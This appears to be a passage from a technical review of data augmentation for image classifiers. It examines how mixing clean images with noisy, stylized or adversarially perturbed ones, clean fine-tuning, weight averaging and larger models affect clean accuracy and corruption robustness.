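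In this model, however, mixing in clean examples has the same effect as weakening the noise in every example. Making half the examples clean is equivalent to dividing the noise's standard deviation by about 1.4. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can respond differently to clean and noisy images, so it may gain more from the mixture than from weaker noise.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, kept half of each batch clean to protect clean accuracy. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training it with Gaussian noise on the other half of the images. They also tuned the noise strength and found that one fixed standard deviation worked better than a range. With these choices, plain noise training made this network more robust on ImageNet-C than almost all earlier methods had.

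Ford and colleagues had found much less benefit from noise a year earlier. They added noise of random strength to every image, so few images were nearly clean, whereas half the images in a half-clean batch keep their finest detail. The studies also used different networks, and Ford and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, so the difference in results is only weak evidence for half-clean batches.

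Rusak and colleagues also kept half of each batch clean, in a more elaborate method that trains a small second network to produce the noise that most confuses the classifier. Another 30% of the batch carried the newest noise, and 20% carried noise from earlier in training so that the classifier would not forget how to handle it. When they added stylized images, they cut the clean share to 25%, with 30% stylized and 45% noisy.

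### Mixing photographs with stylized images

For style transfer, keeping clean images in the training set greatly improves clean accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 45 epochs on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet combined, a training set twice the usual size. Clean accuracy was 74.59%, compared with 76.13% for ordinary training and about 60% for training on stylized images alone. Including the original photographs therefore removed about 90% of the loss in clean accuracy.

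The mixture also made the network more robust. Mean corruption error was 76.7 after ordinary training, 77.3 after training on stylized images alone and 69.3 after training on both. Training on stylized images alone therefore reduced clean accuracy without improving average robustness. That network did better on noise but much worse on brightened, blurred and JPEG-compressed images, many of which still look like photographs. A network that recognizes clean photographs poorly often recognizes mildly damaged ones poorly too.

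All of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, including the one then trained only on stylized images. That network lost much of what it had learned after sixty epochs without photographs. Clean data at the start of training does little to protect clean accuracy if a long phase of corrupted data follows at a high learning rate.

A later experiment nearly eliminated the loss of clean accuracy. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) gave each training image the texture of another training image, at half strength and with a new combination each time. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images and on the original photographs, using separate normalization layers. When the label came from the image that supplied the shape, clean accuracy was 76.2%, 0.2 points below ordinary training. The weaker stylization, the new combinations and the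 separate layers could each have contributed to the improvement over Geirhos and colleagues' result.

Changing the labels turned the small loss into a gain. An image with the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon was now labeled 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Clean accuracy rose to 76.9%, while mean corruption error fell from 75.0 to 67.5. A network trained on stylized images with shape labels alone learns to ignore texture, whereas the mixed labels also reward it for recognizing texture. Because their method processes two images where ordinary training processes one, Li and colleagues also trained a plain ResNet-50 for twice as many epochs. Its accuracy stayed at 76.4%, so extra training does not explain the gain.

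### Choosing the clean share

Training data is often half clean, but the best share depends on how much clean accuracy there is to recover. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained on clean images and adversarial images of four attack strengths, raising the clean share from 20% to 50% in four steps. The table gives results for a WideResNet-28-10. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range.

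| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.19% | 48.27% | 73.31% | 21.81% |
| 33% | 94.56% | 46.63% | 74.86% | 21.50% |
| 43% | 94.35% | 45.36% | 75.42% | 22.21% |
| 50% | 94.91% | 43.71% | 76.52% | 21.14% |

After ordinary training, the same network scored 95.37% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 78.38% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, raising the share of clean training data to 50% reduced the drop in clean accuracy from 5.1 points to 1.9 and barely affected accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the drop was already close to one point, and the same change raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.6. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 gained 4.2 points of clean accuracy with no loss of accuracy under attack.

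Unlike most classifiers, these networks received the strength of the attack as an extra input, which set a scale and shift for every channel, so they did not have to infer from the image whether it was clean. In a related test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 of this kind scored 93.85% on clean images when the input correctly indicated no attack, and 87.44% when it indicated the strongest attack. Without this input, clean and attacked images might interfere with each other more during training, and the best share of clean images could be different.

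The share of clean images seems to matter much less for some corruption-style augmentations. It made little difference in Modas's experiment with PRIME, perhaps because PRIME's blending leaves some clean detail in every augmented image. Noise and full-strength style transfer leave much less clean detail, and networks trained with them depend more on separate clean images.

### Finishing on clean images

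In clean fine-tuning, the network trains on augmented images first and then finishes on clean ones, usually with small weight updates.

*Data Augmentation Revisited* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives a general argument for finishing training on clean images. Strong augmentation narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, but the network fits the clean training images slightly less well. The paper's bound on test error depends on that clean fit, and only indirectly on how well the network classifies augmented images. A final phase on clean images should improve the fit, and the gap should not widen much if the network stays close to the solution it reached with augmentation.

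Their account of what changes in the network resembles the linear model. They divide features into major ones, which nearly determine the category, and minor ones, which are only weak evidence for it. Augmentation mainly disturbs the minor features, so training drives their weights towards zero. Fine-tuning lets the network use the minor features again.

In one run, He and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs with Mixup or AutoAugment, then for 50 epochs without them, and the test loss dropped during those last 50 epochs. They report gains in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a small version of ImageNet, with no increase in total training time. But these augmentations often improve clean accuracy already, and He and colleagues did not design the method to preserve robustness to corruption.

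Xie and colleagues tried the same idea on adversarial images before they developed AdvProp. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized convolutional network, reached 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet after ordinary training and 78.2% after training only on adversarial images. When they trained it on adversarial images for the first 175 epochs and fine-tuned it on clean ones for the rest, it reached about 81.5%, recovering nearly all of the lost accuracy. With the same method, the much larger EfficientNet-B7 scored 0.3 points higher than it did with ordinary training.

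Part of such a recovery may come from batch normalization, because its running statistics follow the most recent batches. Re-estimating these statistics on clean images just before fine-tuning would separate this effect from changes in the weights.

### How much robustness survives

Geirhos and colleagues also took the ResNet-50 they had trained on photographs and stylized images together and fine-tuned it on photographs alone for another 60 epochs. The table gives its clean accuracy, its mean corruption error, and its error on two of the corruptions, on the same scale as the mean.

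| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | Gaussian noise | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 71.4 |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| Both, then photographs | 76.72% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 67.6 |

Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points, to slightly above the level of ordinary training, but undid about 60% of the improvement in mean corruption error. The network kept about three quarters of its improvement on low-contrast images, less than a third on Gaussian noise, and almost none on pixelated images. One reason may be that training on photographs leads the network to rely on fine detail again, which noise and pixelation spoil.

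The apparent gain of 0.6 points over ordinary training comes from an unmatched comparison, because the fine-tuned network had trained for far longer. Li and colleagues' plain ResNet-50 reached 76.4% with either the standard schedule or a doubled one, which suggests that the true gain is closer to 0.3 points. Some benefits of the stylized images lasted. An object detector that started from the fine-tuned network scored 75.1 on the Pascal VOC dataset, compared with 74.0 when it started from the network before fine-tuning and 70.7 when it started from the ordinary network.

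Xie and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning partly overwrites what a network has learned from adversarial images. This was one reason they trained on clean and adversarial images together in AdvProp.

The linear model suggests why some robustness survives fine-tuning and why the length of fine-tuning matters. On clean data, gradient descent closes the gap between each direction's learned weight and its true value at a rate proportional to that direction's variance. Suppose training with noise of variance 0.04 has left a direction of variance 0.1 with 71% of its true weight and a direction of variance 0.01 with 20%. By the time fine-tuning has raised the stronger direction to 97%, the weaker one has reached only 36%. A short phase on clean images therefore restores the more useful detail first and leaves the network fairly insensitive to disturbances in the faintest patterns. With enough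 further training, both weights return to their true values and the network loses its protection against noise.

Sixty epochs is a long fine-tuning phase. Stopping earlier, or keeping a few stylized images in that phase, might have preserved more of the robustness while still recovering most of the clean accuracy. Wiemann and colleagues' schedule avoids a long final phase without noise by alternating clean and noisy epochs.

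### Averaging the weights of two networks

Instead of looking for the right moment to stop, one could average the weights of a robust network and a more accurate one:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{robust}}.$$

The result is a single network, no slower than either of the originals. Changing $\alpha$ gives a whole range of compromises without further training.

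In the linear model, averaging two solutions can at best match training on the right mixture of clean and noisy data. Training on a mixture minimizes a weighted sum of the clean and noisy errors, so no other set of weights can lower one error without raising the other. Averaging is more convenient, however, because finding the best clean share by trial and error means training a new network for each value.

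Averaging the weights of deep networks is riskier, because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, and a network with the averaged weights may not compute it. This may be why Rebuffi and colleagues' blending failed for two independently trained transformers but worked for settings that shared nearly all their weights.

A robust network and its fine-tuned version are better candidates for averaging, since fine-tuning starts from the robust network's weights and may not change them much. Geirhos and colleagues' two networks would make a good test. One has better clean accuracy (76.72%) and the other has better mean corruption error (69.3), so averaging would be worthwhile if it kept most of both advantages. The networks use batch normalization, so the averaged network would need new running statistics.

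Another option is to make the weights of separate classifiers converge during training. In *Auxiliary Training*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues pass clean and corrupted versions of the images in each batch through the same convolutional layers. They then send the clean images to a primary classifier, the network's final layer, and each type of corruption to its own classifier. Late in training, they penalize the squared differences between the classifiers' weights until the weights match, then keep only the primary classifier.

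This method raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 77.09% to 79.47% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.21% to 69.94% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100-C, its error relative to AlexNet's fell from 92.2 to 69.3. This result probably overstates how well the network would handle unfamiliar corruptions, because the training corruptions included noise and blur, which also appear in the benchmark. The method also penalizes differences between predictions and updates the running statistics from clean images only, so it is unclear from the overall results how much merging the weights contributed.

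### Corrupting synthetic images instead of real ones

Another way to protect clean data is to apply more of the corruption to synthetic images. In 2025, Siedel and colleagues drew part of every batch from a million images produced by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The number of images per epoch stayed the same, so synthetic images replaced real ones. The pipeline then stylized real and synthetic images with separate probabilities.

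Synthetic images often have unrealistic textures, but the shapes of the objects are usually good. Siedel and colleagues reasoned that style transfer would remove the unrealistic textures and keep the shapes. When they searched for the best settings, they found that stylizing synthetic images more often than real ones generally worked better, most clearly on the CIFAR datasets. The best share of synthetic images was about half.

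The table shows what each ingredient added for a WideResNet-28-4.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.43% | 48.84% | 61.95% | 24.61% |
| Style transfer | 78.94% | 62.27% | 64.21% | 34.82% |
| Synthetic images | 80.26% | 51.96% | 73.37% | 33.74% |
| Synthetic images, style transfer | 81.25% | 63.69% | 73.09% | 39.23% |
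| Synthetic images, TrivialAugment | 82.27% | 67.10% | 73.72% | 45.57% |
| All three | 82.40% | 71.56% | 73.07% | 48.00% |

Even without synthetic images, stylizing only some of the training images raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Networks overfit easily on these small datasets, and the unstylized images kept their original texture.

Comparing the last two rows is the fairest way to measure the effect of style transfer, because both networks were trained with synthetic images and TrivialAugment. On CIFAR-100, adding style transfer left clean accuracy almost unchanged and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 4.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.65 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.4 points. Each figure comes from the best of three runs, so the small changes in clean accuracy could be due to chance.

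Even so, on all three of Siedel and colleagues' datasets, the best stylization probability for robustness was generally higher than the best one for clean accuracy. They chose a compromise that maximized the average of robustness and clean accuracy.

The large gains from synthetic images on Tiny ImageNet need a caveat because the generator had learned from the full ImageNet, so its images added information that the small training set lacked. The generators had also learned from the images that Siedel and colleagues set aside for validation. This made synthetic data look more useful than it was when they chose their settings, and probably led them to use too much of it.

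## Does the cost shrink with larger models?

In theory, a large enough network should lose no clean accuracy when it trains on a mixture of clean and corrupted images, because it could learn to tell the two kinds apart and classify each as well as possible. In several experiments, the drop in clean accuracy did shrink as networks grew. However, most of these experiments used adversarial images, and larger networks tend to overfit more, which could also explain the smaller drop.

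### Why the cost should vanish

Let $q$ be the clean share of the training pictures. Let $p_c(x)$ and $p_a(x)$ be the probabilities of drawing a particular picture $x$ from the clean pictures and from the augmented ones. If $x$ turns up in training, the probability that it is clean is

$$w(x) = \frac{q\,p_c(x)}{q\,p_c(x) + (1-q)\,p_a(x)}.$$

The predictions with the lowest average loss on the mixture are

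$$P(y\mid x) = w(x)\,P_c(y\mid x) + \big(1-w(x)\big)\,P_a(y\mid x),$$

where $P_c$ and $P_a$ are the probabilities of label $y$ for a clean and an augmented picture that look like $x$. If no augmented picture looks like $x$, then $w(x) = 1$ and the second term disappears. The best classifier for the mixture is then also the best one for clean pictures, whatever the clean share, as long as it is above zero.

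Noise that looks like a real feature weakens this result. Suppose faint noise can resemble the barring on a bird's feathers. Of the pictures that seem to show barring, 80% are clean, and 95% of those show the barred species. The other 20% are noisy and split equally between the two species. The probability that a picture with apparent barring shows the barred species is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. A network that learns this probability will be less confident than it should be on the clean pictures, where the correct figure is 0.95, but it will still choose the barred species. Such noise lowers accuracy only if it is common or misleading enough to change the most probable label.

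If the training data includes clean pictures, a cost must therefore have at least one of four causes:

- The network is too small to represent the best classifier.
- The training set is too small to determine it.
- Training stops before the network reaches it, or settles on something worse.
- Augmented pictures pass for clean ones and carry different labels.

### Testing the conditions

Look-alikes are probably a minor cause. Heavy noise and style transfer are easy to detect, and an experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that even moderate noise does not make the categories overlap. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) found that every pair of pictures from different categories differed by at least 0.21 of the brightness range in at least one pixel value. Noise that shifts each value by no more than half of that, about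 0.106, cannot make two such pictures identical, so a classifier could in principle label all the clean and noisy versions correctly.

Training with noise up to that limit nevertheless lowered a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 86.1%, averaged over 20 runs. The same network scored 88.2% on pictures with that level of noise, so it classified noisy pictures better than clean ones. This suggests that clean accuracy fell because clean pictures differed from the training pictures, not because noise made the categories hard to tell apart. Training with much weaker noise, up to 0.01 or 0.02, did not lower clean accuracy.

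Network size has a clearer effect. Xie and Yuille trained ResNets of increasing depth on adversarial images alone. Going from 152 to 638 layers raised clean accuracy by 6.1 points, to 68.7%, while ordinary training gained only 0.5 points between 152 and 338 layers. If an ordinary ResNet-638 would score about 79.4%, the gap in clean accuracy between the two kinds of training shrank from roughly 16 points at 152 layers to 11 at 638. Xie and Yuille concluded that even very deep networks underfit adversarial images. The remaining gap does not contradict the theory, because these networks never trained on clean images.

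A larger network cannot make up for missing data. In Raghunathan and colleagues' linear example, the harm came from weights that the training data left undetermined, and extra parameters would only have added more such weights. Short training on corrupted images can also lower clean accuracy at any network size, as the AugMix results for ResNet-50 at 90 and 180 epochs suggested.

### Adversarial images across model sizes

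The longest series of matched comparisons comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained eight EfficientNets, from the small B0 to the large B7, on clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps for every model. In the table, "plain mixing" means one shared set of normalization layers, and "separate layers" means AdvProp. The plain-mixing figures and the costs are approximate because Xie and colleagues give several of the plain-mixing results only as approximate differences.

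| Network | Ordinary training | Plain mixing | Cost of plain mixing (points) | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 1.1 | 77.1% |
| B1 | 79.2% | 78.7% | 0.5 | 79.2% |
| B2 | 80.3% | 79.8% | 0.5 | 80.3% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.3% | 0.4 | 81.8% |
| B4 | 83.0% | 82.8% | 0.2 | 83.3% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 83.8% | −0.1 | 84.3% |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.5% | −0.3 | 84.8% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | −0.6 | 85.2% |

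The drop in clean accuracy shrank with almost every increase in model size and became a gain from B5 onwards. The differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the overall change of 1.7 points is too large and too regular for that. Larger EfficientNets also take larger input images, so network size was not the only thing that changed.

The best attack strength also rose with model size. With separate layers, B0 scored 77.6% when the attack could change each pixel by up to one brightness step and 77.1% when it could change each by up to four. B7 scored 85.0% at one step, 85.2% at four and 85.3% at six, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial images.

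Xie and colleagues also classified clean pictures twice with each network, once using the main normalization layers and once using the auxiliary ones. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher with the main layers in B0, but only 1.9 points higher in B7. They take the smaller gap as a sign that large networks represent clean and adversarial pictures more similarly.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because larger networks make fewer errors of every kind. Switching to the auxiliary layers increased the number of errors by 15% in B0, 18% in B3 and 13% in B7, so the relative increase changed little with model size. The gap between the main and auxiliary layers is also not a clean-accuracy cost, since the finished network uses only the main layers.

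ResNets gave a less regular result at the same attack strength:

| Network | Ordinary training | Cost of plain mixing (points) | Gain with separate layers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The drop in clean accuracy more than halved between 50 and 200 layers, but most of that improvement came with the first increase in depth, and ResNet-200 still lost 1.4 points. EfficientNet-B1, which was about as accurate as ResNet-200 after ordinary training, lost only 0.5 points. The network's design and training recipe must therefore matter as well as its size. One difference is that the EfficientNets also trained with AutoAugment.

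### Random noise on two network sizes

The best comparison for ordinary random noise comes from Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-200 on ImageNet for 90 epochs each. The table gives clean accuracy, and each noise column is labelled with the maximum standard deviation of the noise added to the whole image.

| Network | No noise | Noise up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.2 | Patch Gaussian |
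|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 75.6% | – | 76.0% |
| ResNet-200 | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 78.7% |

Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the noise strength separately for each network but settled on the same maximum, 0.1, for both, so the effects on clean accuracy can be compared. Training with noise at that strength lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.8 points and did not lower the ResNet-200's.

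When no setting reached their minimum clean accuracy (76.0% for the ResNet-50), they reported the setting with the highest clean accuracy. The ResNet-50's 75.6% was therefore the highest clean accuracy with noise at any strength they tried. If they tried noise up to 0.2 on that network, it lowered clean accuracy by at least 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 on the ResNet-200.

Patch Gaussian followed the same pattern. It lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.4 points but did not lower the ResNet-200's, even though the larger network trained with larger noisy squares.

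Two networks are not enough to establish a trend. Their accuracy losses at a noise level of 0.1 differ by 0.9 points. That is more than the choice of test pictures would normally produce, but another training run could shift either figure by a few tenths of a point. Ford and colleagues' Inception v3, which is about as accurate as a ResNet-50, lost only 0.4 points at that noise level. Vaish and colleagues' results with a different augmentation, stripe patterns, give some support to the idea that larger models lose less. With separate normalization layers, training on the patterns lowered a ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and raised a ResNet-50's by 0.9.

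On CIFAR-10, using a higher-capacity network did not reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Training with noise up to 0.1 lowered Shake-Shake's clean accuracy from 96.8% to 94.6%, about the same as the 2.1-point drop for the lower-capacity WideResNet-28-10. Shake-Shake also trained for 600 epochs instead of 200, so short training is unlikely to be the cause. Large networks already fit noisy CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, which left little for extra capacity to improve.

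A 2026 method, *Suppress and Diversify*, also shows that larger networks do not always lose less clean accuracy when they are made robust. It identifies filters that respond similarly to clean and corrupted pictures, and replaces the less stable filters with shuffled and flipped copies of the stable ones. It changed the ImageNet accuracy of the small MobileNetV2 from 71.4% to 71.6%, but lowered a ResNet-50 from 75.7% to 74.5% and a WideResNet-50-2 from 78.3% to 76.3%. With modern training recipes, it lowered the much stronger ConvNeXt-base from 84.0% to 82.9%. The method alters the network's filters instead of its training pictures, so these losses are not a clean-accuracy cost as defined here. Removing filters also prevents a large network from continuing to use delicate features on clean pictures, which the theory requires it to do.

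No published experiment appears to have measured the drop in clean accuracy from training with noise, blur or style transfer at a fixed strength in more than two sizes of the same architecture. The claim that this drop shrinks with model size is therefore based on a few pairs of networks and on longer series of models trained on adversarial images.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers show that a large model can gain clean accuracy from altered images without separate normalization layers. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, built an attack that works at three scales. It changes single pixels slightly, while squares of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels can shift much further as a block. If $\delta_s$ is the change at scale $s$, the altered picture is

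$$x_a = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \sum_{s} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}(\delta_s)\Big).$$

The inner clipping limits each change to $\epsilon = 6/255$, and the multipliers $m_s$ are 1 for single pixels, 10 for the smaller squares and 20 for the larger ones. A large square can therefore change by almost half the brightness range, but its pixels all change together, so the object usually remains recognizable.

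Herrmann and colleagues trained on both the clean and the attacked version of each picture, using dropout, which switches off random units of the network at each step. In earlier practice, dropout applied only to the clean pictures, while the attacked ones updated the whole network, which is the version that classifies test pictures. They argue that this favours attacked pictures at the expense of clean ones, so they switched off the same units for both.

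The table gives their results for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, trained on ImageNet. All the networks also trained with RandAugment.

| Additional training pictures | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.92% | 52.46 |
| Random noise on pixels | 79.72% | 52.83 |
| Random changes at three scales | 80.06% | 52.49 |
| Attack on pixels | 80.42% | 47.68 |
| Attack at three scales | 81.71% | 44.99 |

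Training with the three-scale attack raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points. After fine-tuning on clean, higher-resolution images, the network was still 1.8 points ahead, at 83.26% against 81.44%.

The second row is one of the few results for random noise on a transformer, but it is not much help. The 0.2-point loss could be chance, and the noise did not improve robustness, so it was probably too weak to show whether stronger noise would lower clean accuracy.

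Transformers and convolutional networks of similar size also benefit from different augmentations. Umakantha and colleagues compared a transformer with about 22 million parameters to a ResNet-50 with about 25 million. Partial style transfer worked best for the transformer, but RandAugment and AugMix usually worked best for the ResNet. A study that compares a small convolutional network with a large transformer could therefore mistake an effect of architecture for one of size.

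Something similar holds for robustness. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on noisy ImageNet images and found that a transformer's patch size was one of two factors that mattered far more than model size. For example, versions of ViT-B with 32×32-pixel patches fell less in the rankings under noise than those with 16×16-pixel patches.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

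Many users today start from a large model that someone else has already trained, and a short phase of training on corrupted pictures may do its clean accuracy little harm. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, took a ViT-B/16 that had trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection with about 21,000 categories, and then on ordinary ImageNet. They fine-tuned six copies, each on 10,000 pictures with one level of Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. (Despite the title, these were ordinary corruptions and not attacks.)

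Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. Accuracy on clean pictures changed little, if at all, in each of the six copies. But copies trained on one type of corruption, blur or noise, did no better on the other.

This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about model size because Gao and colleagues tested only one size of model. Their test sets had only about 1,000 pictures each, so they could have missed a change of a point or so. The fine-tuning was also very short. Ten epochs of 10,000 pictures is less than a tenth of one pass through ImageNet, and the weight updates were small. Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50 also started from pretrained weights, yet it lost much of its clean accuracy after 60 epochs on stylized pictures alone. How far training moves the weights may matter more than how large or well trained the model was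 at the start.

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned after large-scale pretraining can be much more robust than models trained from scratch. If a pretrained model needs less augmentation to reach a given level of robustness, the user could choose a milder setting and lose less clean accuracy. This would not change the clean accuracy lost at a fixed augmentation strength.

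### Capacity or overfitting?

There are two possible explanations for why larger models lose less clean accuracy. A larger network may have enough capacity to fit corrupted images without fitting clean ones any worse. Alternatively, it may overfit more on a dataset the size of ImageNet, and so benefit more from any augmentation that reduces overfitting. In the second case, learning to fit corrupted images would still hurt clean accuracy as much as in a smaller network, but the reduction in overfitting would offset more of the loss.

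The accounting introduced earlier separates the two. The cost equals the drop in accuracy on clean training pictures minus the narrowing of the gap between training and test accuracy. These invented figures, in percentage points, show how both explanations can lead to the same result:

| Network | Drop in clean training accuracy | Narrowing of the gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 2 | 1 |
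| Large, if capacity explains the fall | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Large, if overfitting explains the fall | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Results from transformers support the overfitting explanation. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, on ImageNet for 300 epochs, using either the three-scale attack or a version that needs less compute because all images share one pattern of changes. With only cropping and mirroring, the baseline scored 72.90%, and the attacks raised this by 0.6 to 2.0 points. With RandAugment and Mixup, the baseline scored 79.85%, and the effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.4. Most of the benefit disappeared when other augmentations had already reduced overfitting.

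Comparing the two transformer studies supports the same conclusion. Herrmann and colleagues' ViT-B/16 has about four times as many parameters as Chiang and colleagues' ViT-S/16, but its baseline accuracy, 79.92%, was hardly better. The larger model evidently benefited little from its size, which left more room for regularization to help. It gained 1.8 points from the three-scale attack, while the smaller one gained about 0.3 from an attack of the same length. The two studies used different training recipes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

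Overfitting alone explains the EfficientNet results less well. If large networks needed more regularization, AutoAugment should also have helped them more than small ones. Compared with simple cropping and mirroring, AutoAugment added 0.5 points to both B0 and B7, while AdvProp added 0.3 to B0 and 0.9 to B7. AdvProp still added 0.7 points to B7 when AutoAugment was already in use, so the two benefits overlapped very little.

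Comparing plain mixing with AdvProp also roughly separates the causes of the trend. Both methods train on the same two kinds of picture, so they should reduce overfitting by similar amounts, and the difference between them mainly reflects the conflict that AdvProp's separate layers remove. For EfficientNets, that difference shrank from 0.9 points in B0 to 0.1 in B7. Over the same range, AdvProp went from 0.2 points below ordinary training to 0.7 above it. Plain mixing therefore improved by 1.7 points relative to ordinary training, with about 0.8 coming from less conflict and 0.9 from a growing benefit of training on both kinds of picture.

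For ResNets, the difference between the two methods shrank from 3.6 points at 50 layers to 2.2 at 200, while AdvProp's gain rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Less conflict would then account for 1.4 points of the 1.8-point fall in cost. These divisions probably understate the role of capacity, because the two kinds of image still share convolutional filters in AdvProp, and a larger network may handle that remaining conflict better too. Both explanations seem to apply to adversarial images, in proportions that depend on the architecture.

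More training data should weaken a benefit that comes from reducing overfitting. When Herrmann and colleagues used the larger ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet, the pixel attack still raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 84.42% to 84.82%, close to the half-point gain on ImageNet. This is weak evidence that reduced overfitting isn't the whole explanation, although the ImageNet-21K models also used higher-resolution images.

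### An experiment to tell them apart

Noise and style transfer need their own test, because they may conflict with clean pictures less than attacks do. A suitable experiment would use one architecture at four or more sizes, such as ResNets from 18 to 200 layers, and keep the picture size the same. Each network would be trained without noise and with Gaussian noise at several fixed strengths. In the runs with noise, half of every batch would be clean, because the theory's guarantee doesn't cover networks that never see clean pictures. Training would continue until accuracy stopped improving, with several random seeds and with ordinary regularization tuned separately for each size.

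To explain why the cost falls in larger models, we need their accuracy on clean training images, which Ford and colleagues recorded only for Inception v3. If the cost falls because larger models have more capacity, the drop in training accuracy should shrink as models grow. If it falls because training on corrupted images reduces overfitting, that drop should stay about the same, while the gap between training and test accuracy narrows by more in larger models.

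Varying the amount of data would provide a second check. On a dataset so large that the network sees each picture only once, the network cannot memorize pictures, and training and test accuracy are nearly equal. Noise then has almost no overfitting to reduce, so any cost must come from a worse fit to clean pictures. If the cost still shrank as networks got larger, capacity would be the reason. If it stayed the same, the gains that large networks have shown on ImageNet would be due more to that dataset's limited size, and they could become losses again as training sets grow.
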